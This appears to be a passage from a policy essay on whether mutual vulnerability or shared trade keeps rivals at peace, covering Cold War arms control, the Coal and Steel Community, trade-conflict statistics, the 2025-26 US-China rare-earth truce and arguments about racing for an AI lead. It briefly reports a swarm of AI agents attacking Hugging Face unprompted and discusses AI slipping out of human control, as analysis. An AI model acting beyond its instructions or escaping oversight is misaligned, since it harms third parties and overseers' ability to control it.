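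The ABM Treaty is the agreement most plausibly explained by mutual vulnerability, because two states would be unlikely to give up defences unless they believed that retaliation kept the peace. Vulnerability also largely explains the hotline and the permissive action links, which were worth having only because a mistake by either side could have killed both. It gave both sides a motive for deep cuts and open inspections too, but decades passed before they had leaders who were ready to act on it. It never gave either government a reason to want the other to prosper. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, even at the height of détente.

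## Whether shared economic gain keeps rivals at peace

The superpowers never depended on each other's wealth, so the Cold War offers little evidence about whether shared prosperity keeps rivals at peace. Montesquieu argued in 1748 that trade naturally leads to peace, because the buying nation and the selling nation come to depend on each other. His supporters cite the peace in Western Europe after 1950, while critics cite the war that broke out between major trading partners in 1914. Political scientists and economists have tried for over forty years to settle the question with statistics.

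### Coal and steel

On 9 May 1950, after France and Germany had fought three wars in seventy years, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that the two countries place all their coal and steel production under a common High Authority, which other European countries could join. Jean Monnet, who ran France's economic planning, had worked out the plan with a few colleagues over the preceding weeks. CVCE's archive collection *The Schuman Declaration* holds nine versions of it, the first dated 17 April.

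In the European Union's text of the *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, Schuman gave two arguments for pooling French and German coal and steel. First, a single market would supply both countries on the same terms, modernise their industries and raise living standards. Second, because armies depended on coal and steel, pooling them would make a war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". The second argument would hold even without any economic gain, because a government that does not control its own steel mills cannot quietly switch them to making tanks. The plan also dealt with a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described. Germany was weak in 1950 but bound to recover, and no German promise to stay peaceful once it was strong would have satisfied the French, so the plan relied on joint control instead.

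France, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg signed the treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) in April 1951, and its High Authority began work in Luxembourg the next year, with Monnet as president. The High Authority's nine members promised not to take instructions from their governments. It taxed coal and steel producers directly, lent them money to modernise, and could fine firms that broke its rules on prices and cartels. A court heard appeals against its decisions, and a council of ministers had to approve the most far-reaching ones. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up at the mines, the High Authority asked the ministers to let it declare a crisis and set production quotas. They refused, and each government looked after its own mines.

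Members of the ECSC therefore gave up real, though limited, control, and the arrangement worked. It is less clear that it kept the peace, because France and West Germany could hardly have fought in 1950 anyway. Allied troops occupied West Germany, which had no army and did not regain most of its sovereignty until 1955. An International Ruhr Authority allocated the coal and steel of its main industrial region, and Schuman promised in the last paragraph of his declaration that the new body would respect that authority's powers while they lasted. The United States had committed itself to defend Western Europe in 1949 and kept a large army in Germany for the rest of the Cold War. Both countries feared the Soviet Union more than they feared each other. France also had a narrower motive, because its steelworks needed coke from the Ruhr while the United States was pressing for more German steel.

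American protection probably made the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) possible, since France would have worried far more about relative gains if it had faced Germany alone. The ECSC gave both countries reasons to keep a peace that others had imposed. That peace has outlasted both the occupation and the Soviet Union, which suggests that those reasons helped. But the American guarantee and democracy in both countries also lasted, so nobody can say how much trade contributed.

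### 1914 and 2022

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the English journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest could no longer pay. He held that an advanced country's wealth lay in credit and contracts, which an invader would destroy by seizing them, ruining its own banks as a result. He thought governments might well fight anyway, because most people still believed that conquest paid, and he campaigned to change their minds. His reputation for having proved war impossible, four years before the First World War, is therefore mistaken. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* summarises him as asserting that interdependence had made great-power conflict too costly to pursue, which is fair as long as "too costly" is not taken to mean "impossible".

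He was right about the cost. Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, and the war impoverished both. But the governments that went to war in 1914 were thinking mostly of security and prestige, which can matter more to them than any plausible loss of trade. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu offered a partial defence of the liberal view in 2012. They pointed out that the war began between powers that were not very dependent on each other, such as Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and that alliances then drew in the great trading nations, which had settled several earlier crises peacefully. Serbia had sent most of its exports to Austria-Hungary until a tariff dispute in 1906, after which it found other buyers. The defence is good but limited, because it implies that trade between Britain and Germany could not stop a war that started elsewhere.

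Rivals sometimes keep trading after they go to war. Britain traded with its enemies until 1 October 1918, according to *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*. Of the goods it eventually stopped exporting to them, it restricted only 20 per cent at the start of the war, and about half were still legal to sell a year later. If leaders expect some trade to survive a war, the fear of losing it will restrain them less than Angell's readers supposed.

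In 2021 Russia supplied over 40 per cent of the European Union's imported gas and more than half of Germany's. German governments had defended the pipelines for decades, partly by arguing that trade would make Russia a better neighbour. Russia still invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and over the next seven months it cut deliveries to one European customer after another. The customers found other suppliers at great expense, and by 2023 Russian pipeline gas made up less than a tenth of EU gas imports. Higher prices initially protected Russia from the loss of sales, and it earned more from oil and gas in 2022 than in 2021.

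Russia and its gas customers did not go to war with each other, which fits a strict version of the claim that trade keeps peace between trading partners. But President Putin may well have expected countries that needed his gas to do little to help Ukraine, in which case their dependence made the attack look less risky. A trade relationship can apparently make a war against a third country seem safer, just as a nuclear stalemate can make smaller wars seem safer. Ukraine's own trade with Russia did not protect it either. Russia was its largest trading partner in 2014, when Russian troops seized Crimea.

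### What the statistics show

A few famous cases cannot settle whether trade usually makes war less likely, so researchers have turned to large datasets. Each observation is usually a pair of states in a given year. Because wars are too rare to study by themselves, researchers usually try to explain militarised disputes, which are incidents in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

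John Oneal and Bruce Russett are the best-known defenders of the view that trade reduces conflict. In *The Kantian Peace* (1999), they studied the years from 1885 to 1992 and concluded that Kant was largely right that democracy, economic interdependence and shared membership of international organisations all reduce disputes. In later work on the same period, they estimated that if both states depend on their trade with each other, the yearly chance of a dispute is 43 per cent lower than for a typical pair. Greater democracy lowers it by 33 per cent, and shared membership of many organisations by 24 per cent.

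Katherine Barbieri found nearly the opposite in *Economic Interdependence* (1996), which used 14,341 pair-years between 1870 and 1938, including 270 disputes and 14 wars. Low to moderate interdependence made disputes less likely, but extensive interdependence made them more likely. Interdependence had no effect on whether states went to war. The finding on war is weak because 14 wars are very few for detecting an effect, but the finding on disputes is harder to dismiss.

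Part of the disagreement comes from what each side measured. Oneal and Russett compare a pair's trade with the size of their economies, while Barbieri compares it with their total trade. Take a poor country with an economy of 100 that trades only 5 with the outside world, 4 of it with one neighbour. On Barbieri's measure it depends on that neighbour for 80 per cent of its trade and looks extremely interdependent. On the other measure the figure is 4 per cent. Barbieri also did not control for distance, as later critics complained, and nearby countries both trade more and quarrel more. (She did control for whether they shared a border.)

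Barbieri's data contain fewer than two disputes for every hundred pair-years. A 43 per cent cut from that level would lower the yearly chance of a dispute from about 1.9 to 1.1 per cent, which is worthwhile but still leaves reason to worry. Most of the pairs are also unlike the United States and China. In the 1999 study, Oneal and Russett left out all but the first year of each world war, and for lack of trade figures they omitted most of the pairs that fought in Korea and Vietnam. They argue that omitting these pairs biases the results against their own conclusion, because many were hostile and traded nothing. That may be true, but the wars people most want to prevent still contribute very little to the averages.

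### Which causes which

Trade and conflict could be negatively correlated even if trade did nothing to prevent conflict, because merchants avoid countries that may soon be at war and governments encourage trade with their friends. In 2004, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated the effects of trade on conflict and of conflict on trade together, using one equation for each. They found that conflict reduces trade but that trade does not reduce conflict. If they are right, the peaceful trading partners in earlier studies traded because they were at peace.

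Oneal and Russett had already tried to answer this objection in *Causes of Peace* (2001), where they tested whether a pair's past trade helps to predict its disputes once its past disputes are taken into account. Across nearly 10,000 pairs of states, they found that it does, most clearly for disputes in which soldiers died. In their earlier estimates, a dispute reduced a pair's trade by only 8 per cent. Other scholars disagree about the size of that effect, and *Rivalries war and trade* cites some studies that find large losses of trade from conflict and others that find hardly any. In 2010 Oneal, Russett and Håvard Hegre reworked the 2004 analysis and reported that trade does reduce conflict once the equations properly account for the size of the two countries and the distance between them.

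A small loss of trade may help answer the charge of reverse causation, but it is a problem for the theory. If fighting reduces trade between two states by only 8 per cent, it is not obvious why the fear of losing trade should deter them from fighting.

Economists have looked for variation in trade that has nothing to do with politics. CSIS describes recent work by Feng and coauthors that uses a quirk of geography to do this. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) remains the most informative study of this kind. It separates how much two countries trade with each other from how much they trade with everybody else.

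Their model starts from bargaining. Each country knows better than its rival how it would fare in a war, and it may exaggerate in order to win concessions. If war would be far worse than peace for both, neither dares to push the bluff very far. If the difference is small, both push too hard and some negotiations fail. The probability that a dispute escalates is

1 − (P − W)² / (4V² × *w*₁ × *w*₂),

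where P is the two countries' combined welfare in peace, W is what they can expect together in war, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are their separate shares of W, and V measures how much they hide from each other.

Suppose V is one half, so that 4V² is 1, and that each country has 14 in peace and expects 10 in war. P − W is then 28 − 20 = 8, and the probability of escalation is 1 − 64/100, or 36 per cent. If the two trade more with each other, so that peace is worth 14.5 to each, the probability falls to 19 per cent. If peace is still worth 14 but each has found other trading partners to fall back on, so that war would leave it with 10.5, the probability rises to about 56 per cent. Trade with the rest of the world reduces how much a country would lose by fighting any one partner.

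Martin and colleagues tested this on about 224,000 pair-years (one pair of countries in one year) between 1950 and 2000. They then used the results to estimate how likely conflict between countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart would have been in 2000 if trade had stayed at its 1970 level.

| Trade with each other | Trade with everybody else | Chance of military conflict in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
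| 2000 level | 2000 level | 4.46% |
| 1970 level | 2000 level | 4.81% |
| 2000 level | 1970 level | 3.41% |
| 1970 level | 1970 level | 3.67% |

Growth in trade between two countries made conflict between them a little less likely, but growth in their trade with other countries made it much more likely. Overall, globalisation raised the risk of conflict between neighbours by about a fifth. The model also implies that globalisation makes a general war less likely, because such a war would cut a country off from all its trading partners at once.

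Martin and colleagues find the harmful effect of outside trade with nearly every method they try. The peaceful effect of trade within a pair is less secure. It is only marginally significant in their preferred estimate, and it disappears when they compare each pair only with itself over time. It is strong again when they isolate changes in trade caused by European tariff concessions to poor countries and by economic growth in third countries. They attribute the discrepancy to bad trade data, which is plausible, since states in conflict keep poor records of their trade. In *Trade in the shadow of war*, Thoenig (2024) has since combined a model of trade with a model of negotiation, so that economists can include the risk of war among the effects of a trade policy.

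Both effects almost disappear beyond 2,000 kilometres, and the United States and China are much further apart than that. Martin and colleagues say this is because distant countries rarely have anything to fight about. The United States and China do have things to fight about, above all Taiwan, so the near-zero estimate may not apply to them. But the study gives no reason to expect trade to keep them at peace.

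Some scholars who believe trade promotes peace doubt that fear of losing trade is the reason. Schneider and Barbieri (1999), in *Globalization and Peace*, found that most of the recent formal theories predicted a negligible effect of trade on conflict, and that one important model predicted more conflict. Trade could increase conflict if it makes one state more willing to give way and its rival responds by demanding more.

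Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, accept that the cost of lost commerce will usually fail to prevent disputes, but propose that economic ties help by letting states show how serious they are. When a leader threatens a neighbour, frightened investors move money out of the country. A bluffer would then back down, so a leader who carries on shows that the issue matters to him, and the other side can make concessions before fighting starts. Gartzke (2007) later argued that open capital markets and economic development explain much of the peace that others credit to democracy, a claim now known as the "capitalist peace". Signalling resolve in this way requires that money can leave freely, and China restricts the movement of capital across its borders. A Chinese threat therefore costs Beijing less in the markets, and Washington learns less from it.

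### Expected trade

Most of these studies measure current or recent trade. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, has argued since the 1990s that leaders care about the trade they expect. A state that depends on imports has a strong reason to keep the peace as long as it believes they will continue, but if it believes its supplier is about to cut them off, it may decide to fight while it still can.

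The reasoning fits into a short sum. Let *g* be what a state gains each year if trade stays open, *a* the damage it suffers if trade closes after it has come to rely on it, and *p* the probability that trade stays open. Peace is then worth

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *a*.

With *g* at 10 and *a* at 15, a state that is 90 per cent sure of its supplies values peace at 9 − 1.5 = 7.5. At 40 per cent, the value is 4 − 9 = −5. If the state expects war to have a net value of −2, it will prefer war whenever *p* is below 52 per cent. A state that had never traded would value peace at zero, so with the same expectation of war it would stay at peace. Dependence on trade therefore makes a state less likely to start a war when it expects trade to continue, and more likely to when it expects to be cut off.

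Japan in 1941 is the clearest example. It bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States, which froze Japanese assets in July after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. In practice, the freeze stopped the oil. Japan's navy had reserves for perhaps two years, and its leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and attack the American fleet, which might have prevented the seizure. Copeland reads Germany's decision in 1914 similarly, arguing that its growing economy feared losing access to foreign markets and raw materials. The German case is more doubtful, since its leaders worried at least as much about Russian railways and troops. The theory is hard to test in general because expectations about trade are harder to document than trade itself, and a historian who knows that a war broke out can usually find a minister who was pessimistic about trade.

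Still, Copeland's theory can explain several things that the volume of trade cannot, such as why Britain and Germany went to war despite trading heavily up to the month it began. The theory also gives a reason to worry about policies that make a rival pessimistic about future trade without making it less dependent on that trade. Critics of American controls on AI chips have said the controls do this.

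### Chokepoints

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave governments another reason to distrust interdependence in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. They observed that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because everybody gains by joining the network that others already use. Countries therefore depend on one another less equally than older writers had pictured. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, as the United States did after 2001 with the records of SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. The state can also shut others out, as when American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iran's banks in 2012.

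A country can hold a chokepoint in goods as well. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in semiconductors and radar, and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Gallium makes up a trivial share of American imports, so it would barely count in the studies that measure interdependence by the value of trade, yet American arms manufacturers cannot easily do without it.

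Prosperity may not bind rivals by itself, because the specialisation that produces much of the gain from trade also produces chokepoints. A government that sees its supplier as a potential enemy will want to give up some of the gain to be less exposed. But using a chokepoint weakens it. In 2010, during a dispute over islands, China held back rare earths, a group of seventeen metals used in powerful magnets and other products, from Japan. Japan then invested in an Australian mine, stockpiled and redesigned products, and over the following decade it cut China's share of its supply from about 90 to about 60 per cent.

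### Tariffs and rare earths, 2025-26

The trade conflict between the United States and China in 2025 tested whether shared economic gain restrains rivals. China had already banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, in response to wider American restrictions on chips. President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods soon after he returned to office, accusing Beijing of allowing the flow of fentanyl. China responded with its own tariffs, and in April it began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. By mid-April, American tariffs on most Chinese goods stood at 145 per cent and Chinese tariffs on American goods at 125 per cent, high enough to stop much of the trade.

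In May both governments cut their tariffs steeply and began to negotiate. Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week that month because it ran short of magnets. The dispute escalated again in the autumn, when the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms. On 9 October China announced much broader controls on rare earths, covering some goods made abroad with Chinese material, and Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent. The two presidents met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed a one-year truce. China suspended the October controls and, shortly afterwards, the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The United States halved the fentanyl tariff to 10 per cent and suspended the rule on subsidiaries.

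The truce has lasted longer than many expected, but the extensions are getting shorter. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments extended it by only two months, from 10 November to 10 January 2027. American officials had considered three to six months, and Beijing wanted an even longer extension, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року* (2026). The Americans complained that China was $17 billion behind on promised farm purchases. In November, days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to AI chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. China still kept its minerals ban on hold until 27 January.

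Both governments clearly held back because the other could hurt them. The Business Times credits Chinese export controls with helping to make Washington back down in 2025, and Chinese exporters did not want to lose the American market. The restraint came quickly, and tariffs above 100 per cent lasted about a month. But it resembles mutual assured destruction more than mutual assured prosperity, since each side gave way to avoid harm and neither seems to have wanted the other to do well. Commenting on the September extension, Wu Xinbo, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, said openly that China could accept two months because the Americans could not end their dependence on Chinese rare earths in that time and would have to come back and ask for magnets.

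There are some signs of a better relationship. The two governments have set up a Board of Trade, which is to choose $30 billion of non-sensitive goods on each side for lower tariffs. That is roughly a tenth of what the United States bought from China in 2025. In Shenzhen Trump said that the board had brought "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship", although it had held its first meeting only six days earlier, by video (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described his government's aim as "to de-risk, not to decouple" (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). If he means it, Washington wants to keep the ordinary trade and remove the chokepoints. Both countries would then still have trade to lose, but less reason to fear each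 other.

Trade figures suggest that the separation has gone further than that. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026), citing the McKinsey Global Institute, reports that American imports from China fell by about $130 billion in 2025 and that other suppliers made up roughly two thirds of the loss. The substitutes were often more expensive, and laptops from South-East Asia cost 20 per cent more on average than the Chinese ones they replaced. Firms that have paid for new suppliers may keep them even if the two governments reach a deal. In the tariff war of 2018 and 2019, affected American companies took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier, so few will hurry back to China because of a two-month extension. Governments are also paying for new sources of supply, on a larger scale. In 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American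 rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price, while China has invested heavily in making its own advanced chips.

Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended* (2026) quotes Einar Tangen, an analyst in Beijing, who told Al Jazeera that the September extension was "a temporary sandbag holding back a structural flood". He may be too gloomy, since governments can renew short truces many times, but the model of Martin and colleagues gives his pessimism some support. As each country finds other partners, a break with its rival would do it less economic harm, so the fear of one restrains it less. Reducing dependence also makes threats weaker over time. If China's leaders believe that their hold over rare earths will be weaker in five years, they have a reason to use it sooner, much as a general with vulnerable missiles has a reason to fire first. But they also know from Japan's example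 that using it again would speed up the search for alternatives. Their choice may depend on how fast American mines and magnet factories open, which is likely to take years, well beyond the truce's expiry in January.

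## The case for racing to a lasting lead in AI

American officials bargain with China over magnets and soybeans, but they talk about AI as a contest that only one side can win. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", a line that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote as typical of the view they oppose. In September 2026, President Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the same month that nothing else would matter if China pulled away on AI, as ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports. Bessent had softened a little by October, when he still criticised AI "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China would be desirable, according to International Business Times'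 *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

### The premises

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had set out the reasoning behind such statements in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In the essay on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject his conclusion but state its four premises fairly.

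The case begins with the claim that very powerful AI is near. Aschenbrenner expected AGI to take over AI research and produce superintelligence about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*.

Advocates of racing argue that machines doing most of a country's research would speed up every field, including weapons, and could give their owner a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2014. Aschenbrenner compared this advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991. *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on his essays, puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, enough for total dominance over an Iraqi army of similar size.

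For racing to make sense, it must also matter who holds this power. People usually fear that an authoritarian government would use it to make its rule permanent and extend that rule abroad. But even a state that cared only about itself would have reason to worry about any rival able to dominate it.

The last premise is that the rival is already racing or soon will be. If so, a state that holds back gives its rival the lead and gets nothing in return, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Similarly, Aschenbrenner thought an early treaty was unrealistic because a state that broke it could win outright by getting a few months ahead.

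Advocates of racing also think that haste has smaller downsides than it seems to. Researchers learn more about AI safety by studying capable models than weak ones, and capable models can do some of the safety research. Slowing AI down might therefore slow that research, and it would delay new medicines and economic growth.

### A lead as a margin for safety

A milder argument for staying ahead doesn't depend on dominating anyone. One of Aschenbrenner's headings, on a reading list from Aalborg University, is "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". A country two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a dangerous model, whereas a country two months ahead will be tempted to carry on. A lead may also bring bargaining power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2024 that democracies should aim for "robust military superiority" through AI.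 *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* recounts that he wanted them to combine it with an offer to share AI's benefits with more and more countries in return for supporting the democracies' strategy.

By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow down as well as stay ahead, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, though he did not ask anyone to stop training models. He also proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

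Amodei would limit any slowdown to the size of the American lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him agreeing with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". If American companies slowed by more than their lead, he argues, Chinese projects could pull ahead while taking the risks the Americans were avoiding. If those projects escaped disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore also wants to keep the most advanced chips from China and to stop Chinese firms from stealing or copying American models. In November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. He asked Congress to require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using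 a much more capable model to build the next one.

The lead he could use up is small. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In May, Anthropic had argued that how well the arrival of very powerful AI goes depends partly on where the most capable systems appear first. The company thought the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the loopholes that help Chinese developers, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes news.

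Some people who share Amodei's worries think even that would be far too short. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes that safety needs many years of slowdown (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group would pause AI research now and seek a deal with China. It would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. In the group's model, the waiting period Amodei wants would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. If the model is right, Amodei's measures use up little of the lead but also add little safety.

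### How Beijing describes the race

Chinese officials took Amodei's September essay as an attack. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody's interest, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere, and warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political security. Xi has proposed open-source development and a global framework for governing AI. Several prominent Chinese scholars, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan, signed a 2024 statement with Western colleagues that described AI safety as a global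 public good.

A government that is behind has an interest in asking the leader to stop racing, so China's conduct is better evidence of its intentions than its official statements. In 2025 the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined Chinese rhetoric and investment and found no support for the view that China was racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on his finding and warn that an American race to beat China could provoke China into racing too. But the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, said in 2025 that his firm was working towards superintelligence. This is one company's goal, not a national programme, but Beijing could adopt it quickly.

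This matters a great deal for the strong case for racing but much less for the milder one. If American companies stopped, a competitor a few months behind would overtake them by continuing its normal work, whether or not its government believed in a race. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts his fears of China more than he demonstrates them, but concedes that the United States can't stop alone.

### How long a lead lasts

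The best measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare models by public release date. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) cites the research group Epoch AI's finding that, on this measure, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk would add about two months, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the technology available to everyone is probably not much further behind than China's best.

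The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has tried to explain the seven-month American lead that Epoch observed. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. That leaves a lead of 6.5 months. The evidence on distillation is scarce, however.

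IFP's estimate implies that slowing down would shorten the American lead by less than it seems. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last, so the lead should depend on the logarithm of the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. A ratio of sixteen is four doublings, so if it gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3¼ months. If American companies gave up half their computing power, the ratio would fall to eight and the lead to a little under ten months. Chinese companies would also have fewer new American models to copy. For these reasons ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down on its own and still keep its lead. The same reasoning weakens the case for sprinting, since companies that copy the leader also speed up when it does.

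American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. Hiding a model's reasoning protects answers to mathematical problems better than it protects computer code, because customers still see what the model does and can test whether the code works. Chinese companies seem to have copied most in coding, which is also the skill most useful for automating AI research. In September Anthropic disclosed a campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models and targeted software engineering and other long tasks. Rivals could also steal a model outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose top level would stop the best-resourced states, and AI companies generally reach level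 two or three. A state that stole a finished model could close most of the gap at once if it had the skill and chips to run and improve it.

Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, is the main reason to think a small lead could grow despite all this. Suppose a leader is seven months ahead of its follower and its first AI-built improvement takes six months. If each later improvement takes 70 per cent as long as the one before, the leader has made three after 14 months, while the follower has made one. Five months later the leader has made eight and the follower two. But if each improvement takes 30 per cent longer than the last, because the easy ideas have gone, the follower is never more than one improvement behind. A leader that kept its best models for its own use would also be harder to copy.

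Nobody outside the companies knows which of these cases is closer to the truth. Amodei, who says AI has sped up since the summer, has a good view of the research but also a large stake in how it looks. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, and a Google executive spoke in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". But a company can write far more code and still have to wait for the same experiments to finish. Amodei says AI cannot yet build its successor without people but may be able to soon.

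### From a lead to dominance

Even a large gap between models might not give one state power over another. Racers seem to imagine a threshold beyond which the state with the best AI can dominate everyone below it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that there may be no such threshold. If AI improves in small steps, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Dominance would then require a long lead, which is hard to get when others can copy or steal the technology. They cite the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, that states can quickly turn AI into military dominance. Drones, for example, have to be built in large numbers, and China has the factories to build them.

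The Gulf War comparison depends on very fast recursive self-improvement. For a seven-month lead to be worth 20 years of ordinary progress, research would have to run about 34 times as fast as usual. The leader would also have to build and deploy its new weapons within those seven months, before its rival's research sped up in the same way, and people would want to check the designs first. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the scarce resource in an economy full of capable AI will be people's capacity to verify its work. The paper is about economic growth, but generals have at least as much reason as firms to distrust a machine's untested design.

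Nuclear weapons also limit what a lead in AI could achieve. If an American first strike and missile defence together stopped 99 per cent of China's 600 or so warheads, six would still get through. By McNamara's account, a few tens of Soviet warheads were enough to restrain Kennedy in 1962. The United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own. That monopoly did not produce lasting dominance, though the United States had few bombs at first and chose not to use them against the Soviet Union.

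Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence might remove the limit imposed by nuclear deterrence. Sensor networks could find submarines, drone swarms could destroy launchers, and missile defences could become nearly impenetrable. This is the best reply available, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly grant it, because they too worry that AI could reveal where nuclear forces are hidden. A leader might also gain a great deal without attacking anyone, by outgrowing its rivals, which nuclear weapons cannot prevent. If two equal economies grew at 20 and 5 per cent a year, the faster would be nearly four times as large as the slower after ten years.

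Still, a state that tried to disarm a nuclear power would risk its own cities on a system that nobody could fully test, and its rival would probably not wait for it to finish building the system. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to AGI. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described. An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very fast, would also make it harder for people to keep control of the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state has no strategic advantage if nobody controls its AI.

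The milder case for a lead is therefore better supported than the strong one. The United States leads by some months, and losing that lead would carry real risks. The belief that such a lead will become lasting dominance depends on a speed-up that nobody has yet measured.

### What would settle it

If IFP's account is right and the new defences against distillation work, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen from about seven months towards thirteen. If the gap stays near seven months, ideas are spreading by routes that the defences don't block, and a lasting lead will be very hard to build.

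Any widening of leads from recursive self-improvement should appear among American companies before it appears between countries. Amodei estimates that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and they have similar access to chips and talent. If automated research makes small leads grow, one company should pull ahead and stay ahead. Outside evaluators could check this if companies let them test the models they keep for internal use. Comparing only public releases would miss a leader that had stopped releasing its best work.

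It will be much harder to establish whether AI can defeat a nuclear deterrent. A government that learnt to track its rival's missile submarines would keep the discovery secret, so the rival would have to plan without knowing whether its deterrent still worked.

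## The case for deterring AI dominance by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. If every leading state expects its rivals to disable any project that nears superintelligence, none gains much by racing to build it. The rivals' motive is fear for their own security, since a government that was no longer sure its nuclear deterrent worked might sabotage such a project rather than wait to find out.

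### The argument

A rival's AI project could threaten a state in two ways. If the rival keeps control of its AI, it may develop new weapons faster than anyone can counter them, perhaps including defences that block nuclear retaliation. If it loses control, the AI could endanger everybody, including the rival's allies. Promises don't help much against either danger. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Even a government that sincerely meant to keep such a promise could lose control of its AI.

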